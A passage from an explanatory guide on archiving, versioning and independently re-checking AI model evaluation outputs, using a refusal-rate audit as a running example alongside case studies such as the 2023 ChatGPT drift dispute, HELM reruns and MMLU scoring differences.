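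| Hugging Face | No comparable promise for an ordinary dataset | Edit files, rewrite the history or delete the dataset; deleting one with a DOI requires the company's help | Optional |
| GitHub | No comparable promise for an ordinary project | Edit files, rewrite the history or delete the project | None of its own, but it can send releases to Zenodo |

Hugging Face and GitHub record every change, which helps people working on the files, but this history disappears if the owner deletes the project. The auditor can use GitHub for her code and Hugging Face for convenient downloads, and put each finished release on Zenodo or Dataverse. She should read the current policies first, because they can change. Size is rarely an obstacle, since Singh estimates that the outputs for a test of a few thousand questions take up a few megabytes.

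### A DOI for one version and a DOI for all

Zenodo registers two DOIs when someone first publishes files, one for that version and one for all versions, according to its help page *What is DOI versioning?* Each later version gets its own DOI. In the page's example, the DOIs for versions 1.0 and 1.1 of a program end in 60943 and 800648, and the DOI for all versions ends in 705645.

You can't tell from the digits in a Zenodo DOI which version it identifies. Zenodo leaves out endings such as ".v1" because a version number might change and a DOI must not. Repositories also write these endings differently, so search services can't rely on them. Zenodo instead links the versions' DOIs to each other in the metadata it registers with each DOI.

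The DOI for all versions always leads to the latest one, as The Turing Way's *citable versioning* explains. If a newspaper cites that DOI for a refusal rate of 15%, and the auditor later relabels the answers and gets 18%, a reader who follows the citation will find the new figure and may think the newspaper made a mistake. OpenAIRE, a European open science organisation, therefore advises that researchers normally cite the DOI of the version they used. The DOI for all versions is better for recommending the dataset in general.

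### Checksums and a manifest

A *manifest* is a list of the files in a release with a checksum for each. This one is for the election audit, with the checksums shortened:

```text
election-audit, release 1.0.0, 1 December 2026

file                version   sha256
prompts.csv         1.0.0     71be...40d2
outputs.jsonl       1.0.0     c85a...19fe
refusal-rule-2.md   2.0.0     0d47...b3a6
labels.csv          1.0.0     3f9a...c07e
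analysis.py         1.0.0     e210...5c8b
```

The list omits the model because the model isn't a file in the release. Every record in `outputs.jsonl` includes the model's name and the time of the call.

A reader computes the SHA-256 checksum of each downloaded file and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. The auditor can also print the manifest's own checksum in her paper. Changing any file changes its line in the manifest, which changes the manifest's checksum, so readers can use that one string to check the whole release.

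Zenodo displays a checksum next to each file. On its page for the poster *DOI Versioning Done Right* (2018), this is an MD5 checksum, which is good enough to detect a damaged download. But someone can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so the auditor should still publish SHA-256 values.

Checksums can also reveal that questions differ when their record numbers match. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's product-matching test and got different questions, all 1,000 record numbers still matched because they only gave each question's position in the list. Checksums of the question texts revealed the difference. If the auditor rewords a question, she should give it a new identifier so that nobody compares answers to two different questions.

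### The compressed-models audit

Singh used these methods to audit claims about compressed models. Developers often say that a model stored with fewer digits performs as well as the original. He collected 17 such claims from research papers, official model pages and software documentation. He later excluded one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources had released the individual outputs for the tests that supported its claim. Three had released outputs for other tests, and 13 had released none. Readers therefore couldn't check how often the two models gave different answers, which average scores don't show. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed copies of one model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 GSM8K questions, averaged over five runs. But on average, only the first copy was right on 9.1% of the questions, and only the second was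 right on 8.5%.

Singh warns against treating the finding about the 16 sources as an estimate for the whole field. A language model extracted the details of the claims in two separate passes, and he resolved the disagreements himself. The passes agreed about the release of outputs for all 11 sources that both covered, but two passes by the same model can make the same mistake. Readers can check his table against the sources, but they can't rerun the extraction because he didn't record the model's exact version, prompts or settings.

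His own release contains 88 output files, one for each combination of four models, two tests and 11 variants. The variants are the original model and ten compressed versions, made with two compression methods, each tuned on five different samples of text. He kept the archives he had sealed when the runs finished, with their checksums, so readers can confirm that the convenient copies match the sealed ones.

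Singh tells readers to cite version 1.2.0. Version 1.0.0 is still public, although it contains verdicts that he has since corrected. He changed the limit on how much two models could differ and still count as equivalent. None of the sources had set a limit in advance, so Singh had used the largest difference each one reported. But those differences were measured results, which the sources had not presented as limits. He went back to the uniform limit of two percentage points that he had registered before the analysis. This reduced the number of claims with too few test questions from four, which he had reported for ten days, to one of the 11 he could assess. That one still depends on an estimate of how often the two models disagreed. Because both versions are public, a reader who remembers the figure of four can find out where it came from.

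The release leaves out the texts of the audited sources because four web pages had no licence permitting republication, and seven papers were under a licence that allowed only the preprint server to distribute them. It instead includes each source's address and version, the SHA-256 values of the saved copies, and a program that downloads the sources again and checks them against those values.

On 31 July 2026, 15 of the 17 sources still matched their checksums. One of the other two sends slightly different code on each visit, so its checksum fails even when the article hasn't changed. For the second, he had no checksum from before he saved his copy, so he couldn't confirm that the copy matched what he had originally read. If a publisher edits its page, a reader can use the checksum to detect the change but not to recover the old wording.

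### Corrections and retractions

Batzner and colleagues have a similar rule for Every Eval Ever. Once they accept a record, nobody may edit its contents, because someone may already have used it in an analysis. For a small mistake, such as a misspelled model name, the contributor adds a corrected record. A `superseded_by` field in the old record points to the new one, and a `preceded_by` field in the new record points back. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a short reason, but they don't delete it.

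In one of their worked examples, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one, without deciding which is right. This is sensible when both tests took place, but a user who downloads only the scores could miss that the result is disputed.

These procedures were still a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described them, because nobody had yet disputed a record. They also create a practical problem, because adding `superseded_by` to an old record changes its file and therefore its checksum. An auditor can avoid this by listing corrections and retractions in a separate file and leaving the old records unchanged.

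### When somebody asks for deletion

Suppose the auditor also published 500 conversations donated by volunteers, and one volunteer withdraws her consent and asks the auditor to delete her conversation. Under the GDPR, she can usually require this if consent was the legal basis for publishing it. The GDPR makes an exception for research that deletion would make impossible or seriously impair, but losing one conversation out of 500 will rarely do that. The auditor must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the published data about her request.

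To satisfy the request, the auditor has to remove the conversation's text from every version and every mirror she controls, including earlier revisions on sites that keep a revision history. For a repository such as Zenodo, she may have to ask the staff to withdraw the affected versions. Marking the conversation as retracted would leave the text public, and publishing a new version without it isn't enough if people can still download the old one.

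A notice of removal can then take the place of the old files, at the same DOI:

```text
Version 1.0.0 of the donated conversations is no longer available.

Withdrawn:    3 February 2027
Reason:       a person asked us to delete their data
Removed:      1 of 500 conversations, with its label
Replacement:  version 2.0.0, with no other changes
Effect:       refusals were 120 of 500 (24.0%)
              and are now 119 of 499 (23.8%)
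```

The notice keeps old citations working and explains why the numbers no longer match. It should not include the person's name, the record's identifier or a checksum of the conversation, because any of these could help someone with an old copy find the deleted text. Readers can still tell from the totals that the deleted conversation contained a refusal. That is harmless here, but for a label such as "mentions an illness", the auditor should leave out the deletion's exact effect on the totals.

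The notice can't fully resolve the conflict. Nobody can recompute the 24.0% from the public files any more, and the auditor can't recall copies that strangers have downloaded. She can limit the damage by depositing donated conversations separately from the 6,000 election records, so that deleting a conversation doesn't change the main audit or its checksums.

### A numbering rule

Software developers often label releases with three numbers, such as 1.0.0, and the same system works for an archive. The auditor raises the third number for a small change that can't affect any result. She raises the second when she adds material without changing the existing data. She raises the first for a *breaking change*, after which someone who repeats an old calculation may get a different result or an error message. Whenever she raises a number, she resets those after it to zero.

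| Change to the election audit | New release number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | 1.0.0 | |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the datasheet | 1.0.1 | Small |
| Add a second scorer's labels in a new file | 1.1.0 | Medium |
| Correct 12 wrong labels | 2.0.0 | Breaking |
| Rename the `label` column | 3.0.0 | Breaking |
| Delete a record | 4.0.0 | Breaking |

Correcting even 12 labels warrants a new first number in the version, because it can change a published result. Suppose model B had 300 refusals in 2,000 answers, and the auditor changes nine labels from "answer" to "refusal" and three from "refusal" to "answer". The refusal rate goes from 15.0% to 15.3%, so the published rate no longer matches the files. If she adds answers from a fourth model, she should put them in a new file, so that a program that averages every row of the old file still produces the same result.

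Batzner and colleagues make a similar distinction for their schema. Maintainers can add a field as a routine decision, but a breaking change needs a proposal and a public discussion.

Each file also has its own version number. When the auditor corrects the labels, `labels.csv` goes to 2.0.0, while `outputs.jsonl` stays at 1.0.0 with the same checksum. A reader can then see that the rate changed because of the labels and that the model's saved answers did not change. Each release also needs a date, because version numbers may not follow the order of publication. For example, the auditor might publish 1.2.0 after 2.0.0 to fix a mistake for people who still use the older labels.

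### What the law asks developers to keep

Auditors who archive model outputs may keep more than the law requires of the companies they test. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields notes that signatories must also protect the documentation from unintended changes.

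That documentation covers matters such as licensing, training data and energy use. According to its text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the code puts the additional documentation duties for models with systemic risk in a separate chapter on safety and security. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, but this is much less than a record of every prompt and answer.

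New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful models, originally required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. That version, which the legislature passed in 2025, also required them to keep the records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

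The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, replaces the old article with one that omits that duty. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. If they redact part of a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years. The new article does not require them to keep the prompts and outputs behind the summaries.

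## Checking a published audit from its archive

If an auditor has published her records, a reader can check most of the audit without asking her or the model's developer for anything. He should start with the easy checks, because a missing file or a miscount can make the harder ones pointless.

### The order of the checks

Suppose a checker downloads the election audit, with its 400 prompts, three models and five answers per prompt from each model. He works through these steps:

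1. Verify the checksums against the manifest. If one differs, he has a damaged download or another version, and he finds out which before going on.
2. Recount the records and compare the totals with the paper. There should be 400 × 3 × 5 = 6,000 labels, and each combination of prompt, model and repeat should appear once. The number of missing or redacted texts should match the auditor's list of 360.
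3. Look for empty and duplicate answers. Hundreds of identical one-line refusals are normal. But if a model gave the same 300-word answer five times at temperature 1, the harness or the provider probably returned a stored copy, and the audit has one answer where it reports five.
4. Recompute every number in the paper, preferably with new code. The auditor's own script would repeat any mistake in it.
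5. Rescore a random sample by hand, without looking at the existing labels.
6. Vary the analysis choices. He can count partial refusals as refusals, for example, or leave out the 40 late answers, and see whether the conclusion changes.
7. Rerun some of the prompts, if the model still exists. If he did this first and got a different refusal rate, he wouldn't know whether the model had changed or the auditor had miscounted.

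A reader checking the scores by hand should sample the refusals and the answers separately. Suppose the archive has 900 outputs labeled as refusals and 5,100 labeled as answers, a refusal rate of 15%. The reader checks 100 of each and finds that four of the labeled refusals are really answers and two of the labeled answers are really refusals. If those error rates hold across the archive, it contains 900 × 0.96 + 5,100 × 0.02 = 966 refusals, or 16.1%. The lower error rate has the larger effect because there are so many more answers. However, two errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the reader should check several hundred more answers before reporting that the published figure is wrong.

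### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions about whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. An automatic judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's programs without edits in March and 10% in June. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". OpenAI denied making GPT-4 worse to save money, but many users already suspected it and took the study as confirmation.

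Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), examined the test data and found that all 500 numbers were prime. A model can therefore score 100% by always answering "prime" or 0% by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics. They then gave the same four snapshots 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

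The coding score fell for a similar reason. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected the whole answer because of them, even if the program inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that the study showed a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable one). In slides from October 2023, they said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model. The change could still break software that ran GPT-4's code automatically.

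Chen and colleagues revised both tests. They added composite numbers to the mathematics questions, and they also judged the programs after removing the extra text:

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime and composite numbers (revision) | 84% | 51% |
| Programs accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs accepted without the extra text (revision) | 52% | 70% |

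The correction reverses the coding result, which becomes an improvement from 26 correct programs to 35. With only 50 problems, some of that improvement could be chance. The revised study later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, as Price's *Journal Article* (2024) announced.

The revised mathematics result is harder to reconcile with the critique. A model that almost always answers "prime" would score about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, not 84%. The choice of composites probably explains most of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. The revision includes easier numbers such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. The March version got that one wrong, but it may have classified many others like it correctly. The critique's phrase "equally bad" is therefore too strong for easy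 numbers. Its main criticism still holds, because the June version usually skipped the step-by-step reasoning specified in the prompt, and a model that skips this reasoning may be able to do the task.

The two sides also quoted different answers to the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor printed a March answer about 19,997 that lists the possible factors and declares the number prime without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues later printed another March answer to that prompt, with more than 30 divisions written out. Both answers came from the same snapshot, so a checker would need many saved answers to each question to find out how often the model wrote out the divisions and how often it skipped them.

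Other results in the study don't depend on the prime numbers. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5, and 27% of its opinions changed between March and June. When they asked each version the same questions twice, only 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers changed, so the difference between versions is much too large to be ordinary randomness. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June.

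Chen and colleagues' revised preprint still contains numbers that a checker should recompute. According to the text, the March and June versions gave exactly the same output for more than 90% of a set of visual puzzles, but according to a figure caption, more than 60% of the outputs changed. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop of 4.2 points, but the caption gives 4.5. Chen and colleagues released their questions and the models' responses, so anyone can settle the first discrepancy by counting the matching responses. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had just published a harsh critique, thanked them for making the experiments so easy to reproduce.

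### Official HELM records and local reruns

The problems in the ChatGPT dispute were the choice of questions and the scoring. Batzner and colleagues found several faults of a different kind when they reran part of HELM with its official recipes. They ran three open models with about seven billion parameters each (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on fourteen tests. They matched questions by a checksum of the prompt and its correct answer, then counted how often the official and local scores were equal. This method counts two different wrong answers as agreement, since both score zero.

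On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The recipe sets the temperature to 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on each run, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the chance that two independent runs are both right or both wrong is 0.09 + 0.49 = 58%. If it gets the question right 2% of the time, the chance is 96%. Two runs of an unchanged model can therefore agree on 92% of a test's questions if the model answers many of them nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

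A recount would also show that the official WikiFact files hold only one answer per question, though the recipe asked for five. One of the scores gives credit if any of the five is right, so in the official files it was always identical to the score for a single try. The local files hold all five answers. A model that is right 10% of the time on one try has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of being right at least once in five, so this score did not measure quite the same thing in the two sets of files. Batzner and colleagues consider the 92% consistent with random sampling, but they can't rule out that a change in the software serving the models contributed a little.

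The largest disagreement was on the reasoning test where Pythia's official answers were empty and scored zero. HELM's more detailed logs show that Pythia had produced text, but every answer began with a line break. The recipe treats a line break as the signal to stop, so the software cut off everything after it. The official run had apparently gone through the hosting company Together AI, while the local run used Hugging Face's software and its answers were not emptied this way. The converted records alone show the empty answers but not their cause, and even the logs don't show why the hosted model started with a line break when the local one didn't.

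The product-matching test allowed no comparison because the same recipe had selected different examples. Batzner and colleagues confirmed that a change in row order was the cause by running HELM with two versions of pandas, the data-processing library it uses. The version from the time of the official run selected the official examples, and the newer one selected the local examples. Because they could produce and remove the mismatch by changing the version, this is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

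Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. The questions matched, the answers weren't empty, and the recipe didn't call for random sampling, but the answers still differed. The cause could be a different copy of the weights, compression, the number format or the software that generated the text. The records don't contain enough detail about the official run to tell which.

### A self-audit of inferred prompt structure

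Authors can also use saved outputs to check their own conclusions. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), eight open models listed the rules, conditions and other parts that prompts contained. Sarkar sent each request several times and measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of items they shared by the number of distinct items across the two. For example, the lists A, B, C and B, C, D have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. He ranked the models by their average overlap, then examined seven claims and assumptions behind the study. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported.

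To test the ranking, he drew 10,000 random samples from his own prompts, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each sample. In the usable samples, gpt-oss:120b came last 99% of the time. The top model kept its place only 68% of the time, which is unsurprising because its score came from three prompts and the runner-up's from 22. A reader who chose the top model in the original table would have been relying on those three prompts.

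Another problem was that he hadn't written down his rule for which measurement to keep when he had measured a prompt in more than one round. If he kept the one from the round with the larger budget, 35 of the 127 combinations of model and prompt gave the same list every time (27.6%). If he kept the earliest, 26 did (20.5%). Both rules are reasonable, but switching between them changed the results for four of the eight models. In his first attempt at this comparison, he replaced one row of the table instead of recalculating all of it, and got a difference of four percentage points instead of seven. A checker who varies an analysis choice should therefore rerun the whole calculation each time.

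The code and its documentation also disagreed. Sarkar wanted to know how many repeats a user needs before the average number of items in a list settles. According to the documentation, the average had settled when it was within 5% of its long-run value, but the code required it to be within 0.05 items of that value. Under the documented rule, 80 of 98 combinations settled before the last repeat, but only 50 did under the rule in the code. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the published number exactly without revealing the mistake.

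He also withdrew a finding that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu could not do the task at all. His program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged the attempt as a connection failure, but reasoning models can take longer than that. When he tried 11 models that the provider still offered, one needed 77.7 seconds. His archive also contained five successful answers from a Zhipu model. The time limit is the most likely explanation for the failures, but he couldn't confirm it because the provider no longer offered the DeepSeek and Zhipu models he had originally tested. By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after he finished collecting data, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available.

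Sarkar could still do most of this work because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He writes that half the paper would be impossible to refute if he had kept only the summary tables. His result of one claim in seven is useful as evidence of where to look for problems, because unrecorded merging rules, time limits and tiny samples are common in much larger audits too. It is not an estimate of how often evaluations fail, since it comes from one small study of an unusual task and he chose which claims to examine.

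### 103 checks out of 103

Kaplanski reports a much better result for his study of recursive loops, with all 103 numerical checks reproducing within tolerance. He fed a model's output back to it for at least 30 steps, inserted other text partway through, and tested whether the output ended up in a different group of similar texts. He released 3.3 GB of saved sequences from 37 experiments. Recomputing the results from these took about two hours on a 40-core machine, while generating new sequences would have cost about $200. He recommends using the saved sequences to reproduce his exact numbers, and generating new ones to test whether the same procedure gives comparable results on current models.

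The perfect score shows only that Kaplanski's own scripts matched the numbers in the paper to summary tables his code had built from the sequences. This check catches typing errors and figures left over from an earlier draft, which are common, but it can't detect a poorly chosen calculation. For example, he had originally reported that a program could predict with 80% accuracy where one kind of loop would end up. That figure would have passed a check against its table too, but it fell to 73% once he stopped the same families of prompts from appearing in both the program's training data and its test.

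The checks also don't cover claims made in words. Kaplanski describes the share of sequences that left their original group and stayed out as monotone, meaning it never falls as the inserted text gets longer, but his table gives 79% for 1,500 tokens, 74% for 2,000 and 78% for 3,000. With about 100 sequences at each length, the dip could easily be chance, so the general pattern may be right. Still, a checker should compare a paper's text with its tables, as well as the tables with the data.

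### Whether the outputs are authentic

Every reanalysis starts from the files the auditor chose to publish. She could have edited or invented some answers before computing the checksums. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that a model wrote it. The provider may also have used a different model from the one she requested. Sarkar acknowledges that he requested models by name and can't prove which weights produced the answers.

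How well a checker can test this depends on the model:

- For an open-weight model, he can run the published weights over the saved answers and see how probable each token was. At temperature 0, almost every token should be the most likely one or very close to it. A text that a person or another model wrote will contain many tokens that the weights rate as improbable.
- For a closed model that is still available, he can pick prompts at random, collect several new answers to each and compare them with the archive. A match makes invention unlikely, but a mismatch may only mean that the model has changed.
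- For a closed model that the provider has withdrawn, he can look for inconsistencies, such as repeated response identifiers or token counts that don't fit the text. He can also ask the provider to look up some of the identifiers, if it still has the logs and is willing to help.

A careful forger could pass the last of these tests. A provider could prevent most forgery by digitally signing each response. The signature would show that the text came from the provider, but the checker would still have to trust the provider about which weights it had used.

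### Fair prompts and today's model

A reanalysis also can't show that the prompts were a fair sample. Anyone who opened the file could at least see the 500 prime numbers. But if an auditor tried 2,000 prompts and published only the 400 with the most embarrassing answers, the archive could be complete, authentic and free of errors and still mislead. The checker can compare the prompts with the population they are supposed to represent, or write a new set from the same description, but can't see the prompts the auditor left out.

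The saved answers also don't show how the model behaves today. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Someone who perfectly reproduced the first results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model users had two months later.

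### Timestamps, preregistration and independent collection

If every record has a timestamp, the checker can compare the dates with the provider's announcements. An answer attributed to gemma3:12b on Sarkar's endpoint must be mislabelled or false if it is dated after 15 July 2026, when the provider withdrew that model. However, the timestamps come from the auditor's own computer, and she can change them. Depositing a checksum of the output file with an outside repository on the last day of collection gives better evidence. It proves that the file existed by then and rules out later editing, such as changes made after she saw which results attracted attention. It doesn't rule out answers she invented before the deposit.

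In a *preregistration*, the auditor deposits a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan lists the prompts, scoring rule, exclusions and main calculations. The checker can then separate the results the auditor planned from those she found by trying several analyses. If Sarkar had registered a rule for merging his rounds, he would have had one headline figure instead of two. Kaplanski makes this distinction in his paper, where he says he designed four tests of an unexpected dip in his results after seeing it. But a registered plan can still be bad, and a test of 500 prime numbers would have been just as misleading if it had been registered.

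Independent collection gives the strongest protection against invented answers and faulty harnesses, because two teams with separate software and accounts are unlikely to make the same mistake. While Chen and colleagues were comparing fixed versions of ChatGPT, *ChatLog* (2023), a separate project, was recording its answers to questions from 21 test sets, some daily and others monthly. Repeated recording can show whether a change was sudden or gradual, which two snapshots can't. Independent collection has to take place while the model is still running, so someone has to arrange it before any dispute arises.

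The two teams should expect some disagreement. In the election example, a model answers 356 of the 400 prompts consistently and refuses the other 44 half the time. If each team collects one answer per prompt, their labels will agree on about (356 + 22) / 400 = 94.5% of the prompts. Complete agreement would be a reason to suspect that one team had copied the other. Teams that use the same host can also agree because it sent both of them the same wrong model. The second team should therefore use a different host if there is one.

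## Comparing models with archived outputs

A reader who trusts two sets of records can use them to compare the models that produced them, without running either model. This is often the only way to compare a current model with one its provider has withdrawn. The comparison is fair only if the two tests were similar enough that different results reflect differences between the models.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

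| Condition | What to compare in the records | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | Checksums of the question texts | One model gets easier questions |
| Same adapted prompt | The full messages, with the system prompt and any solved examples | An extra instruction changes one model's answers |
| Compatible settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning, tools, harness | One model runs out of tokens or has better tools |
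| Same scorer version | Name, version and instructions of the scorer | One model faces a stricter scorer |
| Known dates | Time of each call and of each score | The facts, the host or the scorer changed in between |

The settings should be compatible but need not be identical, because models accept different settings and need different values. A limit of 500 tokens may be plenty for an ordinary chat model but cut off a reasoning model before it answers. The auditor can give the reasoning model a higher limit, record both limits, and use the stop reasons to check that neither model reached its limit.

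Sometimes a model needs a different prompt from the others in a comparison. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions on 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, gave every model the same five solved examples per subject and used the same prompts for all of them except Claude. It disclosed the exception and published all the raw prompts and answers, so readers can judge whether it affected the results.

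For agents, the settings include the program that gives the model its tools. Batzner and colleagues collected results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. With Claude Code as the program, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. Someone who compared the models without knowing which program each had used could conclude that either one was better.

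### Two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was 48.8, far below the roughly 63.7 its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test software. Three programs gave the model slightly different prompts and, more importantly, had different ways of deciding which answer it had chosen:

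- The test's original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The highest of the four is the model's answer, even if the model would rather have written another word.
- HELM lets the model write. If the most likely next token is "Zygote", the answer is wrong, even if the right letter was the most likely of the four.
- The January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness compares the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

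| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 6.6 points in HELM but loses to it by 3.9 in lm-eval-harness. LLaMA 65B scores about 15 points lower in lm-eval-harness than in HELM, while GPT-NeoX scores almost 8 points higher, so no fixed correction can convert HELM scores into lm-eval-harness scores.

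Recording the harness's name isn't enough to prevent such mistakes. Volunteers later changed lm-eval-harness to match the original code, so the way it calculates MMLU scores depends on the version. Saved text isn't always enough to convert results from one scoring method to the other. If an archive contains only the word "Zygote", it doesn't show which of the four letters had the highest probability. An auditor who wants to allow both methods also has to save the letters' log probabilities.

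### One loss and two perplexities

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For each token in the text, the *loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The tester adds up the losses, divides the total L by a count N, and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

To calculate perplexity, some programs divide the total loss by the number of tokens, and others divide it by the number of words. According to Batzner and colleagues, the same total loss gives the model OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. A developer who compressed the model and compared a per-word result with an old per-token one would think compression had made the model worse, even if the total loss had not changed.

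The choice between per-token and per-word perplexity also affects comparisons between models. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word. If the total loss is the same in both calculations, Llama splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into about 1.05. Dividing by more tokens lowers Llama's average loss, so per-word figures are fairer for comparing models that split text differently.

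### A paired test

Suppose models A and B each answered the same 400 election prompts once. A refused 60 (15%) and B refused 40 (10%). With item-level records, a reader can also see which prompts they were:

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| A answers | 15 | 325 | 340 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The models behaved alike on 350 prompts, which reveal nothing about which of them refuses more often. All the evidence is in the other 50. If the models had the same overall refusal rate, those 50 should split about evenly, like coin tosses, but A was the one that refused in 35 of them. *McNemar's test* measures how unusual such a split is. With b prompts that only A refused and c that only B refused, the statistic is

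(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0

and the p-value is about 0.005. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.007.

The difference between the refusal rates is 5 percentage points. With n prompts, its paired standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(50 − 1) / 400 = 0.0175

so the 95% margin is about ±3.4 points. A reader who has only the totals must treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. He pools them to get a common refusal rate of 100 in 800, or 12.5%, and calculates

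SE = √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 400) = 0.0234

which gives a margin of ±4.6 points and a p-value of about 0.03. To get the precision of the paired test from totals alone, he would need about 714 prompts per model instead of 400.

The totals also don't determine how strong the paired evidence is, because A's refusal rate is 15% and B's is 10% however much their refusals overlap. If no prompt had made both models refuse, 60 prompts would be refused only by A and 40 only by B, and McNemar's statistic would be 4.0. If A had refused all 40 prompts that B refused and 20 others, the statistic would be 20.

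This calculation uses one answer per prompt. If the archive has five answers to each of the 400 prompts, they don't make 2,000 independent pairs, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The reader can instead compute each model's refusal rate on each prompt, subtract one model's rate from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of the 400 differences by √400 to get the standard error. Prompts that share a wording aren't independent either, so the reader can estimate the error by resampling whole groups of related prompts.

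Some of the 50 disagreements may only reflect random sampling, but the 35 prompts that only A refused and the 15 that only B refused are still worth reading. If most of the 35 are requests for false notices about polling dates, A's higher refusal rate may be a good thing.

A reader who compares many pairs of models will find some differences by chance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran 18 McNemar tests to check whether newer or larger models are better at judging other models' answers. They used only the items on which both judges had given a readable verdict. They then applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 18 p-values to be below 0.05/18 (about 0.0028), the next smallest to be below 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Only two of the 18 differences passed. The election result, with a p-value of about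 0.005, would have failed if it had been the smallest of 18.

### Scoring old and new outputs together

When a scoring rule changes, an auditor has to score both the old and new outputs with the new rule. Suppose her original rule labelled 15% of last year's answers as refusals. She rewrites it to include partial refusals, and the new rule labels 20% of last year's saved answers and 18% of this year's answers as refusals. The refusal rate has therefore fallen by 2 points. Comparing this year's 18% with the original 15% would have shown a 3-point rise, because the original rule didn't include partial refusals.

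Perspective, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time and didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored it before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts with a score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper says 49%), although the texts were the same.

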